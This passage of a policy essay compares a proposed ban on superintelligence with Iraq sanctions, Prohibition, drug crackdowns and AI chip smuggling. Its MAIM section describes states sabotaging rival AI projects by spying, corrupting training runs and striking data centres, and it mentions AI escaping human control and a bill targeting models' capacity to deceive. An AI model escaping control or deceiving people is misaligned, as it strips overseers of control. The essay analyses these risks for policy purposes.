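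Sanctions under the draft could avoid the harm done in Iraq. Refusing to sell a country AI chips would mostly damage its economy over several years and would not cut off its food. But the article also permits "economic sanctions" and sets no limits on them. A wide embargo on a poor country that imports its food could hurt people in the same way as in Iraq, especially if the government had no working ration system. Members could reduce this danger by exempting food and medicine from the start and keeping open the means to pay for them. They should also arrange for independent health surveys, since the sanctioned government has a strong incentive to exaggerate the deaths and the governments imposing the sanctions have one to play them down.

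### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think rival governments will sabotage each other's AI projects with or without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

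They argue that a state racing to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. If it keeps control, it could dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone could die. They therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it finishes. Large data centres are too exposed to protect, and building them underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A government that understands this has little reason to start the race.

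The saboteurs could begin by spying on a developer's messages and then quietly corrupt training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack cooling or power systems, first with software and then with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that no government has to rely on espionage alone.

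A mistake at the bottom of this ladder would do far less harm than the invasion of Iraq. Ruining an innocent company's training run wastes money but kills nobody. But because the harm would be smaller, governments would accept weaker evidence and make such mistakes more often. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in how often training runs fail on their own, because this would hide an attack. It could also lead a government whose training run had failed for ordinary reasons to blame a rival and retaliate.

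Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that governments would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies watching chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or mistake harmless work for one. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the point at which AI begins rapidly improving itself may be too late and too hard to see, so states would need to set an earlier threshold for acting. An earlier threshold would give more protection against a real race, but it would also lead states to act against more projects that were never going to produce superintelligence.

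Karl Mueller, a RAND specialist on preventive war, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. He also doubts that China would necessarily want to stop an American project, and suggests it might prefer to let the Americans go first, steal the results and put them to better use. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival, which leaves less reason for extreme measures against a state that seems to be ahead. If he is right, countries have less reason to fear conquest, but an AI that escapes everyone's control would still be a danger.

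The calculation about errors is worrying when applied to MAIM, because a government that expects a rival's superintelligence to mean extinction will set L so high that very weak evidence would seem enough to justify an attack. C is also enormous when the target is a nuclear power, since an attack could start a nuclear war, but not when the target is a weaker country. The United States and China would probably hesitate to bomb each other, but either might bomb a third country on evidence about as weak as the case against Iraq.

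Data centres have already become targets in war. During the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, the Associated Press reported (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). The strikes disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. An Iranian news agency said Iran had chosen the Bahrain site because the centres supported enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, but nobody has publicly established whether the strikes affected that work. The damaged sites were still offline in September (Hindustan Times, 2026, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*).

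Those strikes were part of a wider war and were not aimed at stopping superintelligence. They support the claim that data centres are hard to defend, since fences and guards don't stop drones. They also show that striking a data centre used by both an army and a bank harms the bank's customers.

### Would a secret AI project be easier to judge than Iraq's weapons?

A large secret AI project would be easier to find than a stock of anthrax. It needs thousands of scarce chips, a lot of electricity and skilled staff, any of whom might talk. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so intelligence agencies could keep track of many of them. They expect a determined agency to notice a large project but admit that a small one, with a few researchers and ordinary hardware, might go undetected.

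Deciding what the project is for would be harder. Nuclear engineers could test whether an aluminium tube would work in a centrifuge, and the IAEA could explain its answer to other governments. No comparable test shows whether a training run will lead to superintelligence, which nobody has built. A Chinese project to find new drugs and a project to automate AI research could use the same chips and many of the same methods, so two honest inspectors with full access to the same data centre might disagree about what it is for.

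A treaty can avoid part of this problem by banning something measurable. Training above a fixed number of operations would be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not need to guess intentions. But missing chips could cause the same difficulty Iraq had. A government that lost or scrapped 5,000 chips without keeping records would be unable to prove that it had not hidden them. Members should therefore destroy chips only in front of inspectors and agree in advance how many missing chips would justify which response.

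AI also differs from Iraq in how much time there would be to investigate. Blix wanted months for inspections in 2003, and waiting carried little risk because Iraq was nowhere near a bomb. A forbidden training run could finish in days or weeks. MIRI's draft gives an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain, which is quick for diplomacy and leaves little time to discover that an informant is lying. If chips were monitored continuously, fewer decisions would depend on a hurried judgement about a hidden site.

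### Who is ready when a shock comes

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws a lesson from how the Iraq war began. From 1997, a group around a think tank, the Project for the New American Century, had argued for removing Saddam. Some of its supporters joined the Bush administration, but they were one faction among several, and George W. Bush had campaigned on a "humble" foreign policy. The attacks of September 11, 2001, had nothing to do with Iraq, but they made hostile states and terrible weapons seem like more urgent threats, and the faction that already had a plan for Iraq became dominant. The public had not been demanding an invasion before the administration began to argue for one.

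Shlegeris thinks an AI disaster well short of extinction could do something similar. If terrorists used AI in a terrible attack, the public might expect rules against misuse. But the people who gained influence might be those most worried about AI taking over, and they might choose bad policies or carry out good ones badly. Shlegeris has spent his career on that danger, so he is partly warning people who share his concern.

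One case cannot show how often this happens. Other shocks have helped people who wanted fewer controls, and an AI disaster might strengthen people who want their own country to be the first to build more powerful systems. Some supporters of the war may also have wanted access to Iraqi oil. If so, the faction's ideas explain less about why the war happened than Shlegeris suggests.

A policy improvised in a panic could easily be worse than one planned before the crisis. The State Department had organised a large study of how to run Iraq after Saddam, but the Pentagon made little use of it, and the occupation authorities then dissolved the Iraqi army, with disastrous results. People drafting AI treaties now could write down what evidence would justify sanctions or force, and what evidence would count against them, before a crisis makes people frightened or angry. Then, after an attack, a government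 would find it harder to present an old ambition as a response to new facts.

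## Black markets, violence and corruption

A ban on a product affects everyone who buys or sells it, whereas sanctions and air strikes target governments. Such bans often create black markets.

People who keep selling after a ban have to hide from the police, lose some goods to seizure and risk prison, which makes supply more expensive and raises the price. Some buyers give up and others pay more, and how much money reaches the criminals depends mainly on this response. Because the sellers can't settle disputes in court, they may use violence, as bootleggers did. They may also bribe officials to ignore them or to raid their competitors.

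### How a stricter ban can raise criminal income

Economists measure that response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is −0.5, a 1% price rise cuts purchases by 0.5%. Demand is inelastic when the elasticity is between 0 and −1.

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, worked out what this means for a banned product. They assume that many sellers compete, so the price just covers the cost of supply, including seized goods and the risk of punishment. Tougher enforcement raises that cost, and the price rises with it. For a small change,

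percentage change in spending = (1 + e) × percentage change in cost

where e is the elasticity, a negative number. When demand is inelastic, 1 + e is positive, so buyers spend more in total even though they buy less.

For a larger change, suppose that enforcement raises the price by 50% and that the elasticity is the same at every price. Spending is then multiplied by 1.5 to the power of 1 + e:

| Elasticity | Quantity bought | Total spending |
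|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Falls 18% | Rises 22% |
| −1.5 | Falls 46% | Falls 18% |

With inelastic demand, the illegal trade takes in over a fifth more money than before, but a government that looked only at consumption would count both cases as successes.

In the model, the extra money pays for hiding and for replacing lost shipments, or compensates sellers for the risk of prison, so it does not make the average smuggler rich. Sellers who escape arrest do earn more, because the price rises to cover losses they avoided. The trade also uses more people and equipment as consumption falls.

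Data on illegal sales are scarce, and Becker and colleagues warn that no estimate of the price elasticity of demand for drugs is reliable. Most estimates are around −0.5, meaning that a 10% price increase reduces the quantity bought by about 5%. Addicts probably respond more to prices over several years than over a few months. If −0.5 is about right, enforcement against suppliers usually increases the total amount users spend on drugs.

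The model also shows how harmful a product must be before this kind of enforcement is worthwhile. At an elasticity of −0.5, the harm a dose does to others must be more than twice its price, even if policing costs the government nothing. For a $10 dose, that means more than $20 of harm. At −1.5, about $7 would be enough. If a forbidden AI training run might kill everybody, the expected harm is far above this threshold, so the model is no argument against a ban on superintelligence.

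Becker and colleagues argue that a tax on a legal product can reduce consumption by more than the best possible ban, because the government collects money that smugglers would have spent on avoiding detection. Their argument assumes that legalisation would not itself make the product more popular, and they admit the evidence on this is unclear. The US government's share of the revenue from Nvidia's H200 sales to China works a little like such a tax. It could reduce total sales, but it would not stop a rich buyer with a dangerous project.

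### How much Prohibition reduced drinking

After 1920 the US government could no longer measure how much people drank. Researchers have had to infer it from arrests for drunkenness, deaths from liver cirrhosis and alcoholism, and hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis, according to The Conversation's *How Prohibition changed the way Americans drink 100 years ago*.

Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), concluded from statistics of this kind that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60 or 70% within several years. It hardly changed immediately after repeal, and took about another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

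All of these measures of drinking have problems. Police may arrest more drunks when the public mood is against drinking, tainted liquor can raise the death rate even if people drink less, and cirrhosis takes years to develop. Average consumption had also fallen to about two gallons of pure alcohol a year by 1916, before national Prohibition began, so comparing Prohibition with earlier years overstates its effect.

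Jeffrey Miron later reached a less favourable conclusion in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999), which found that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. He suggested that demand might be inelastic, that the ban might have made alcohol more attractive, or that evading it cost so little that prices hardly rose. He thought existing data gave some support to the last explanation.

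The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* argues against Prohibition, but it cites price quotations that Irving Fisher, an economist who supported the ban, collected to show that it was working. By his figures, the price of beer rose by more than 700% and the price of spirits by 270%. If alcohol prices overall tripled and drinking fell to two thirds of its earlier level, Americans spent about twice as much on illegal alcohol as they had on legal alcohol. But Fisher's quotations may not represent what most people paid.

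National Prohibition seems most likely to have caused a moderate drop in drinking. Consistent with this, *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that it reduced deaths from cirrhosis by about 10 to 20%, though the earlier state bans had very little effect on cirrhosis.

Marc Law and Mindy Marks (2020), however, found in *Did Early Twentieth-Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?* that state bans lowered death rates, using the different dates at which states went dry. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dills and Miron, since alcohol also kills in many ways that don't involve the liver.

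After Prohibition ended in 1933, some counties allowed alcohol and others stayed dry. In *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, David Jacks, Krishna Pendakur and Hitoshi Shigeoka find that infant mortality rose by 4.0% in counties that allowed alcohol and by 4.7% in neighbouring dry counties, whose residents could easily cross the border to buy a drink. They attribute roughly 27,000 infant deaths between 1934 and 1939 to repeal. Counties chose whether to allow alcohol, so those that did may have differed in other ways, but the result is a serious point in Prohibition's favour.

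### Whether Prohibition increased murder

*Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?* (Owens, 2011) compared American states that banned and legalised alcohol at different times, and found that murder rates did not rise on average when a state made the trade a crime. Many people infer that bootleggers were responsible for the high national homicide rate during Prohibition because it fell after repeal, but the comparison between states does not support this.

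Bootleggers killed people during Prohibition, but drunken homicides fell. In a 2014 LSE blog article, *Evidence from prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market*, Emily Owens explains that this fall roughly offset any rise in black-market killings. Some state bans reduced the total number of homicides. The growth of cities and Roosevelt's New Deal spending on relief and public works explain the national homicide trend better than the alcohol trade does.

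Statistics from the period rarely record why someone killed. *The American Temperance Movement and Market-Based Violence* (Owens, 2014) therefore uses victims' ages to distinguish violence over markets from drunken violence. In modern data, a policy that increases fighting over markets while reducing intoxication raises the homicide rate for people in their twenties relative to younger and older people. Owens found a similar narrowing in victims' ages between 1900 and 1940, as the bans spread. Gang killings therefore probably increased, even though the average homicide rate did not change.

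Brendan Livingston reached a different conclusion about cities. *Murder and the Black Market* (2016) follows 64 cities year by year from 1911 to 1929 and attributes an increase in homicides to the state and national bans. Both results could be right, because gangs fought mostly in cities and a state average includes farms and small towns. Livingston's period ends before the Depression and the New Deal, so they don't confound the results, but it also leaves out repeal.

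Jacks and colleagues' figure for infant deaths works out at about 4,500 a year, while the United States had roughly 12,000 homicides in 1933. Black-market killings could have outweighed a health benefit of that size only if they made up more than a third of all homicides and reduced drunkenness prevented none, which is very unlikely. Violence alone therefore doesn't show that Prohibition was a mistake, though people who drank without hurting anyone also lost out.

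### Agents and permits

Corruption is harder to count than murder because both parties to a bribe want to hide it. In 1931 the Wickersham Commission, which President Hoover had appointed to study law enforcement, reported that the federal Prohibition service had made nearly 18,000 appointments since 1920 and dismissed 1,604 people for misconduct, including bribery, extortion and theft. That is about one dismissal for every eleven appointments, and presumably some corrupt agents kept their jobs.

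Becker and colleagues point out that most legal brewers and distillers left the business after the ban on alcohol. Their replacements were better at supplying illegal bars and at evading or bribing the police and courts.

Some of the alcohol came from legal stocks, because the law allowed whisky as medicine and officials issued permits to withdraw it from bonded warehouses. George Remus, a lawyer who became one of the biggest bootleggers, bought distilleries and drug companies to get these permits, then diverted the whisky to illegal buyers and paid officials to protect the business. When a permit is worth a fortune, people have a strong reason to bribe the official who can sign it, even in a trade without violence.

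### Why drug crackdowns in Mexico led to killings

The drug trade gives better evidence than Prohibition of how enforcement affects violence. Felipe Calderón, who became president of Mexico in December 2006, sent the army against drug traffickers, and killings rose steeply over the next few years. His party, the PAN, supported the campaign more strongly than its rivals did.

Melissa Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, compared towns where a mayoral candidate from the National Action Party (PAN) narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, since a few votes decided each election. Drug-related violence rose substantially after the narrow PAN victories. Dell's evidence suggests that crackdowns weakened the local gang and that rivals then tried to take its territory.

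Dell also modelled the road network to predict where traffickers would go when a PAN victory made their usual route harder to use. Drug traffic moved to the predicted routes and violence increased along them, so looking at only one town would miss part of the harm.

Juan Camilo Castillo, Daniel Mejía and Pascual Restrepo found in *Scarcity without Leviathan* that when Colombian authorities seized more cocaine, less reached Mexico and violence there rose within months. The effect was larger near the US border and where several cartels operated. They explain that a shortage raises prices enough to make the remaining trade more valuable, as in Becker's result, so the gangs have more to fight over. They estimate that the fall in Colombian supply could account for 10 to 14% of the increase in Mexican violence between 2006 and 2009.

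Illegal markets are not always violent. In *Does Illegality Breed Violence?* (2009), Richard Snyder and Angélica Durán-Martínez argued that officials who sell protection to traffickers can limit violence among them, as they did in Mexico for much of the twentieth century. Killings increased when those arrangements broke down. Fighting corruption can therefore increase violence, at least for a time, and low violence in a black market may mean that traffickers are bribing the police.

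### How many AI chips smugglers have taken to China

The smuggling of American AI chips into China is the only black market in AI that anyone has tried to measure. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's.

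Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first was to count chips diverted from legal supply chains. Indictments and press investigations described about 282,000 H100-equivalents, a figure Epoch AI reduced because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Based on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, it assumed that about a quarter of the trade is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. (A note to the report gives the upper end as 60%.) This method gives an estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

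The other method starts with sellers inside China. Reporters had found dozens of them, some with a handful of chips and others with thousands. Epoch AI multiplied a plausible number of sellers (38 to 150 for 2024) by a plausible yearly volume for each (about 200 to 12,000 chips) and added a share for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave about 700,000 chips. It then combined the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the first.

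The two methods draw on some of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Two cases make up almost nine tenths of the known diversion. One consists of allegations against employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

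An earlier estimate came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000 chips, and possibly anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended this work to 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the models:

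| Estimate | Year | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |

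The chip counts are fairly close. Epoch AI's compute figures are higher mostly because it thinks smugglers carried newer, faster chips. But its estimate of the resale market borrows parts of the CNAS model, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS result, so the three estimates in the table are far from independent.

Prosecutors have since brought larger cases. In the biggest one that Epoch AI describes, the Justice Department accused Supermicro employees, including an executive, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment states explicitly that $510 million worth arrived there between April and May 2025, and suggests that most of the rest did too. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on October 1, 2026.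 Prosecutors allege, but have not yet proved, that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries, and the FBI says the buyer was the Chinese government.

### Which steps the chip trade has repeated

Chinese demand for American chips continued under the controls. CNAS notes that among the 22 notable models that were developed entirely in China by 2025 and whose hardware was known, only two were trained on Chinese chips. American chips were faster, more plentiful and easier to program.

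Smuggled chips also carry a price premium, though a modest one compared with the premium on beer in the 1920s. Epoch AI thinks they may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one reported deal, servers that would have cost about $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million. But the Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests that the shortage was not severe then.

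Chip smugglers operate more like George Remus than like a street gang. They buy chips through companies that look legitimate, and the Supermicro allegations concern people inside the supply chain. CNAS estimated that three reported deals earned smugglers about $140 million, more than double the annual enforcement budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that polices the controls. With that much money, a smuggler could offer an employee or inspector many years' salary to ignore one shipment.

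Changes in the rules seem to affect smuggling much as the model predicts. In April 2025 the Commerce Department restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. According to the Financial Times, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between then and July. Demand on the black market appeared to fall when the department allowed the H20 again, but China then discouraged imports of the chip, so nobody knows how long the drop lasted. A legal substitute probably keeps some buyers away from smugglers, and governments lose that advantage when they ban it too.

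None of the cases that CNAS and Epoch AI describe involves a shooting or a gang war, for several reasons. China does not forbid the sale of these chips within its borders, so a dealer there has less to fear from the law and may even be able to take a dispute to court. The buyers are companies that place large orders, sometimes for thousands of chips, and a dealer who cheats one of them may lose the rest. Chip dealers also have no sales territory to defend, whereas alcohol and drug sellers served millions of people in small amounts and often had to control a place to do it.

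An international ban would remove some of this protection. If China and the United States both outlawed private sales, as they might under MIRI's draft agreement, dealers everywhere would be unable to use the courts. A truckload of chips would be small, anonymous and worth millions of dollars, which makes robbery likely. But there would still be few buyers able to run thousands of chips, so a war like Mexico's seems unlikely, and bribery and fraud are the harms to expect first.

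A black market in models would work differently, because copying a file costs almost nothing. The first thief might sell a stolen model for a high price, but each buyer could then resell it or give away copies, so the price would soon collapse. Sellers would have little income to fight over, although nobody could take the model back.

Evasion could undermine an AI ban much more than it undermined Prohibition. A law that stops a third of all drinking prevents a good part of the harm from drink. The export controls on chips can also succeed partly, because they are meant to slow China down and every chip that smugglers fail to deliver helps. But a ban on superintelligence could stop 99 dangerous projects and still fail because of the hundredth. CNAS mentions one order of 2,400 H100 chips for $120 million. At the speed developers usually achieve, those chips could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24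 operations in about two weeks.

Chips already smuggled into China would make a treaty harder to start. Nobody outside China knows whether there are closer to 300,000 or 1.6 million of them, and the Chinese government may not know either, because the dealers have good reason to keep quiet. An honest Chinese declaration could therefore look false to American intelligence. CNAS wants whistleblower rewards, more money for enforcement and chips that can report their location, all of which would reduce that uncertainty.

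### Near-beer and today's AI

The size of a black market also depends on how much the law forbids. The Eighteenth Amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them. In October 1919, Congress passed the Volstead Act, which set the limit at 0.5% alcohol, and ordinary beer is several times stronger than that. Many supporters of the amendment had thought it was aimed at whisky and saloons, and had expected to keep their beer and light wine.

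The low limit spared the police from arguing about which beers could make someone drunk. But it also removed the legal substitute that might have satisfied many moderate drinkers, and the law lost some of its supporters as a result. Congress legalised beer of up to 3.2% in the spring of 1933, months before repeal, but by then the black market had been growing for thirteen years. It is unclear how much smaller it would have been with legal beer, since no state tried that under national Prohibition.

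Critics of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act make a similar complaint. Reason magazine says the act's list of forbidden traits would cover models already in use, and objects that its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A company could therefore face prosecution for ignoring a serious risk that its model had a forbidden trait, even if it never meant to build superintelligence.

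Some of the traits are hard to define, such as the capacity to "greatly accelerate" AI research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Reason says people could argue about whether a doubling is great enough. Another trait, according to Roll Call, is the capacity to deceive humans. The Volstead Act was broad but precise, since a chemist could measure the alcohol in a bottle. A company would have no comparable test for whether its model had the capacity to deceive.

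Sanders and Casar had raised their threshold for superintelligence from matching people to beating them before Reason's article. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, opposed the earlier version as going too far, although he wanted an AI agency and thought a temporary pause might be necessary.

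When Casar introduced the bill, he said that it would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The pause does apply only to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. But the ban on forbidden traits, which Casar himself highlighted, has no such threshold, so his statement does not answer Reason's later objection. A better defence is that nobody can safely wait until superintelligence exists before making it illegal, so the law has to stop development earlier.

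Even so, it matters a great deal where a ban applies. A ban on the largest training runs affects a small number of companies with enormous data centres. If courts read the list of traits literally, the bill could also make offenders of ordinary businesses and people who had downloaded a capable open-weight model. That would give an AI black market a very large number of customers, which the chip trade lacks. Congress could avoid much of this by setting measurable thresholds and exempting models already in general use.

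Casar's proposed "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement might be narrower, but it would also need to define the term. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term once without defining it.

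## Shifts to more dangerous or less visible forms

A ban affects what black-market sellers offer as well as how much they sell. They prefer goods that are easy to hide, which may be more dangerous than the goods people bought before. A limit on AI training could similarly push developers towards methods that are harder for inspectors to detect.

### Why smugglers prefer whisky to beer

In 1986 the cannabis campaigner Richard Cowan published an article called "How the Narcs Created Crack", according to Filter's *Infographic*. In it he proposed an "iron law" that the harder the police enforce a prohibition, the more potent the drugs become. The economist Mark Thornton applied the idea to alcohol in a 1991 paper for the Cato Institute.

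The argument is that a smuggler's risk depends mostly on bulk. Suppose hiding places, bribes and seizures add $10 to the cost of every litre of liquid, whatever is in it. A litre of pure alcohol takes up 20 litres as 5% beer, which adds $200 to its cost, but only 2.5 litres as 40% spirits, which adds $25.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a litre of pure alcohol cost $40 as beer and $50 as spirits before the ban. Under the ban it costs $240 as beer and $75 as spirits. Beer used to be the cheaper way to get drunk, but it now costs more than three times as much as spirits, so many drinkers will switch to spirits even if they prefer beer.

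Prohibition favors strong drink only if the seller's risk grows with volume. If courts punished sellers by the dose, strong drink would have no such advantage. Stricter enforcement can also make a drug weaker by the time it reaches the buyer, because high prices tempt sellers to dilute it.

### Stronger drink under Prohibition

Americans had been moving from spirits to beer for decades before Prohibition. *United States Dietary Trends Since 1800* reports that between 1850 and 1919, yearly consumption per person, measured as pure alcohol, fell from 1.9 to 0.8 gallons for spirits and rose from 0.1 to 1.0 gallons for beer. Prohibition reversed the trend. Thornton writes that Americans had spent about equally on beer and spirits before the ban, and that almost everything produced during it was spirits or fortified wine. The second claim probably understates home brewing, which nobody measured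 well. In 1934, the year after repeal, people drank twice as much alcohol in beer as in spirits.

Prices moved in the direction the iron law predicts. Irving Fisher's figures imply that the price of beer relative to spirits roughly doubled.

Individual drinks also got stronger. Thornton says most estimates put them at 150% or more of normal strength, or at least 50% stronger. Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023) gives this as a 150% increase, which would be far larger. Either way, Dills and Miron estimate that deaths from cirrhosis fell, so stronger drinks did not cancel out the benefit of less drinking.

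### The poison in industrial alcohol

Industrial alcohol stayed legal during Prohibition because factories needed it for products such as paint and solvents. To keep people from drinking it, the government had manufacturers add poisons such as methanol and benzene, and gave them a tax exemption if they added enough, according to National Geographic's *Americans knew their booze was poisoned*. Bootleggers stole the alcohol and tried to remove the poison, but often failed. Methanol, which can blind or kill, is hard to separate from drinkable alcohol by ordinary distillation.

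According to Edward Behr's history of Prohibition, cited by Snopes, poisoned drink had killed 750 New Yorkers by 1926. Thornton quotes a national figure of 4,154 deaths from poisoned liquor in 1925, up from 1,064 in 1920. This comparison makes the rise look larger, because deaths from alcoholism in general had hit a low just before enforcement began. The government's additives did not cause all the poisonings. Some moonshine was badly made, and in late 1919 about 100 people in New England died from whisky containing wood alcohol (methanol) that a gangster had stolen from a chemical company, according to the Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *Prohibition in the United States*.

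Charles Norris, New York's chief medical examiner, saw many of the bodies and still asked people not to blame the government too harshly. He said nobody had found a practical way to keep alcohol usable in industry but unfit to drink without making it somewhat poisonous. This is a fair defence of adding some poison, but a weaker one of increasing the dose, which the government did after it was clear that people were drinking the alcohol anyway.

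### From OxyContin to heroin

The best-measured shift to a more dangerous drug followed a change to OxyContin, a legal painkiller made by Purdue Pharma. The pill released the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours, but people could crush it to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced it with a version that was much harder to crush, and misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% over the next few years.

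The new OxyContin pill reached every state at once, so comparing heroin deaths before and after would mix its effect with those of other drug policies. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states where many people had misused OxyContin with states where few had. Heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in both groups until 2010, then rose faster where misuse had been common. They rose by 3.1 per 100,000 people for each percentage point by which the new pill reduced misuse. Extending the result to the whole country, Alpert and colleagues attribute as much as 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the new pill.

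*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) uses monthly data to date the shift from oxycodone to heroin. Oxycodone use stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracked showed a similar downward change in trend, so a general crackdown is an unlikely explanation. Heroin deaths rose most in states that already had both a large heroin market and heavy oxycodone use.

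Neither team found that the new pill saved lives overall. Evans and colleagues estimate that it led to one heroin death for each opioid death it prevented.

Heroin deaths began rising sharply just when the pill changed in 2010. Some medical researchers object that heroin use was already rising before then. Alpert and colleagues do see a slight increase in deaths from 2007, but it doesn't explain the sharp rise that followed. A survey of 153 OxyContin users also suggests that people switched to heroin, though the sample was small and not random. A third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those had switched to heroin. Only 3% of the 153 had stopped misusing drugs.

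Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the same comparison to 2017 and found worse results. They estimate that the reformulation added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 and 8.7 in 2017, or about 28,000 deaths in 2017. Their explanation is that people who moved from pills to heroin enlarged the illegal market, and that dealers then met the demand with fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, and mixed it into other drugs such as cocaine.

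The 2017 figure is less certain than the earlier ones because Powell and Pacula had to estimate what would have happened if nobody had misused OxyContin, and every state had some misuse. The kind of heroin on sale could also explain some of the deaths, if OxyContin misuse happened to be higher where heroin was powdered. Fentanyl is a white powder, so dealers could mix it more easily into the powdered heroin common in the eastern United States than into the black tar heroin common in the west.

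OxyContin users turned to heroin because it was cheap and already on sale nearby, not because it was compact, so the case is an awkward example of the iron law of prohibition. It is better evidence that making a product harder to use may save nobody if a more dangerous substitute is easy to get.

### What brought fentanyl

At first sight, fentanyl fits the iron law much better. It is roughly 50 times as strong as heroin. Undark reported one researcher's estimate that all the illegal fentanyl entering the United States in 2016 would have fit into about ten industrial barrels. Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis, two public health lawyers, argued in 2017 that fentanyl was the predictable result of suppressing first prescription painkillers and then heroin.

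Sentencing law may also have encouraged the shift to fentanyl. US federal law sets a five-year minimum sentence for 100 grams of a mixture containing heroin or 40 grams of a mixture containing fentanyl. At equal purity, a fentanyl dealer could carry about 20 times as many doses as a heroin dealer before facing that sentence.

But the ban on heroin can't explain when or where fentanyl replaced it. Heroin had been illegal in the United States since the 1920s, and fentanyl took over only in the 2010s. Heroin is also illegal across Europe, where fentanyl has stayed rare outside a few countries such as Estonia.

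Jonathan Caulkins, who studies drug policy at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the iron law "bogus". He points out that much of the fentanyl now entering the United States comes in 120-milligram pills that contain only about two milligrams of fentanyl. If bulk mattered so much to Mexican traffickers, he argues, they would smuggle the pure drug and press the pills in the United States. Keith Humphreys of Stanford notes that legal products, including cannabis and wine, have become stronger too. Beletsky has said the law does not always hold, though he still considers it a useful rule of thumb.

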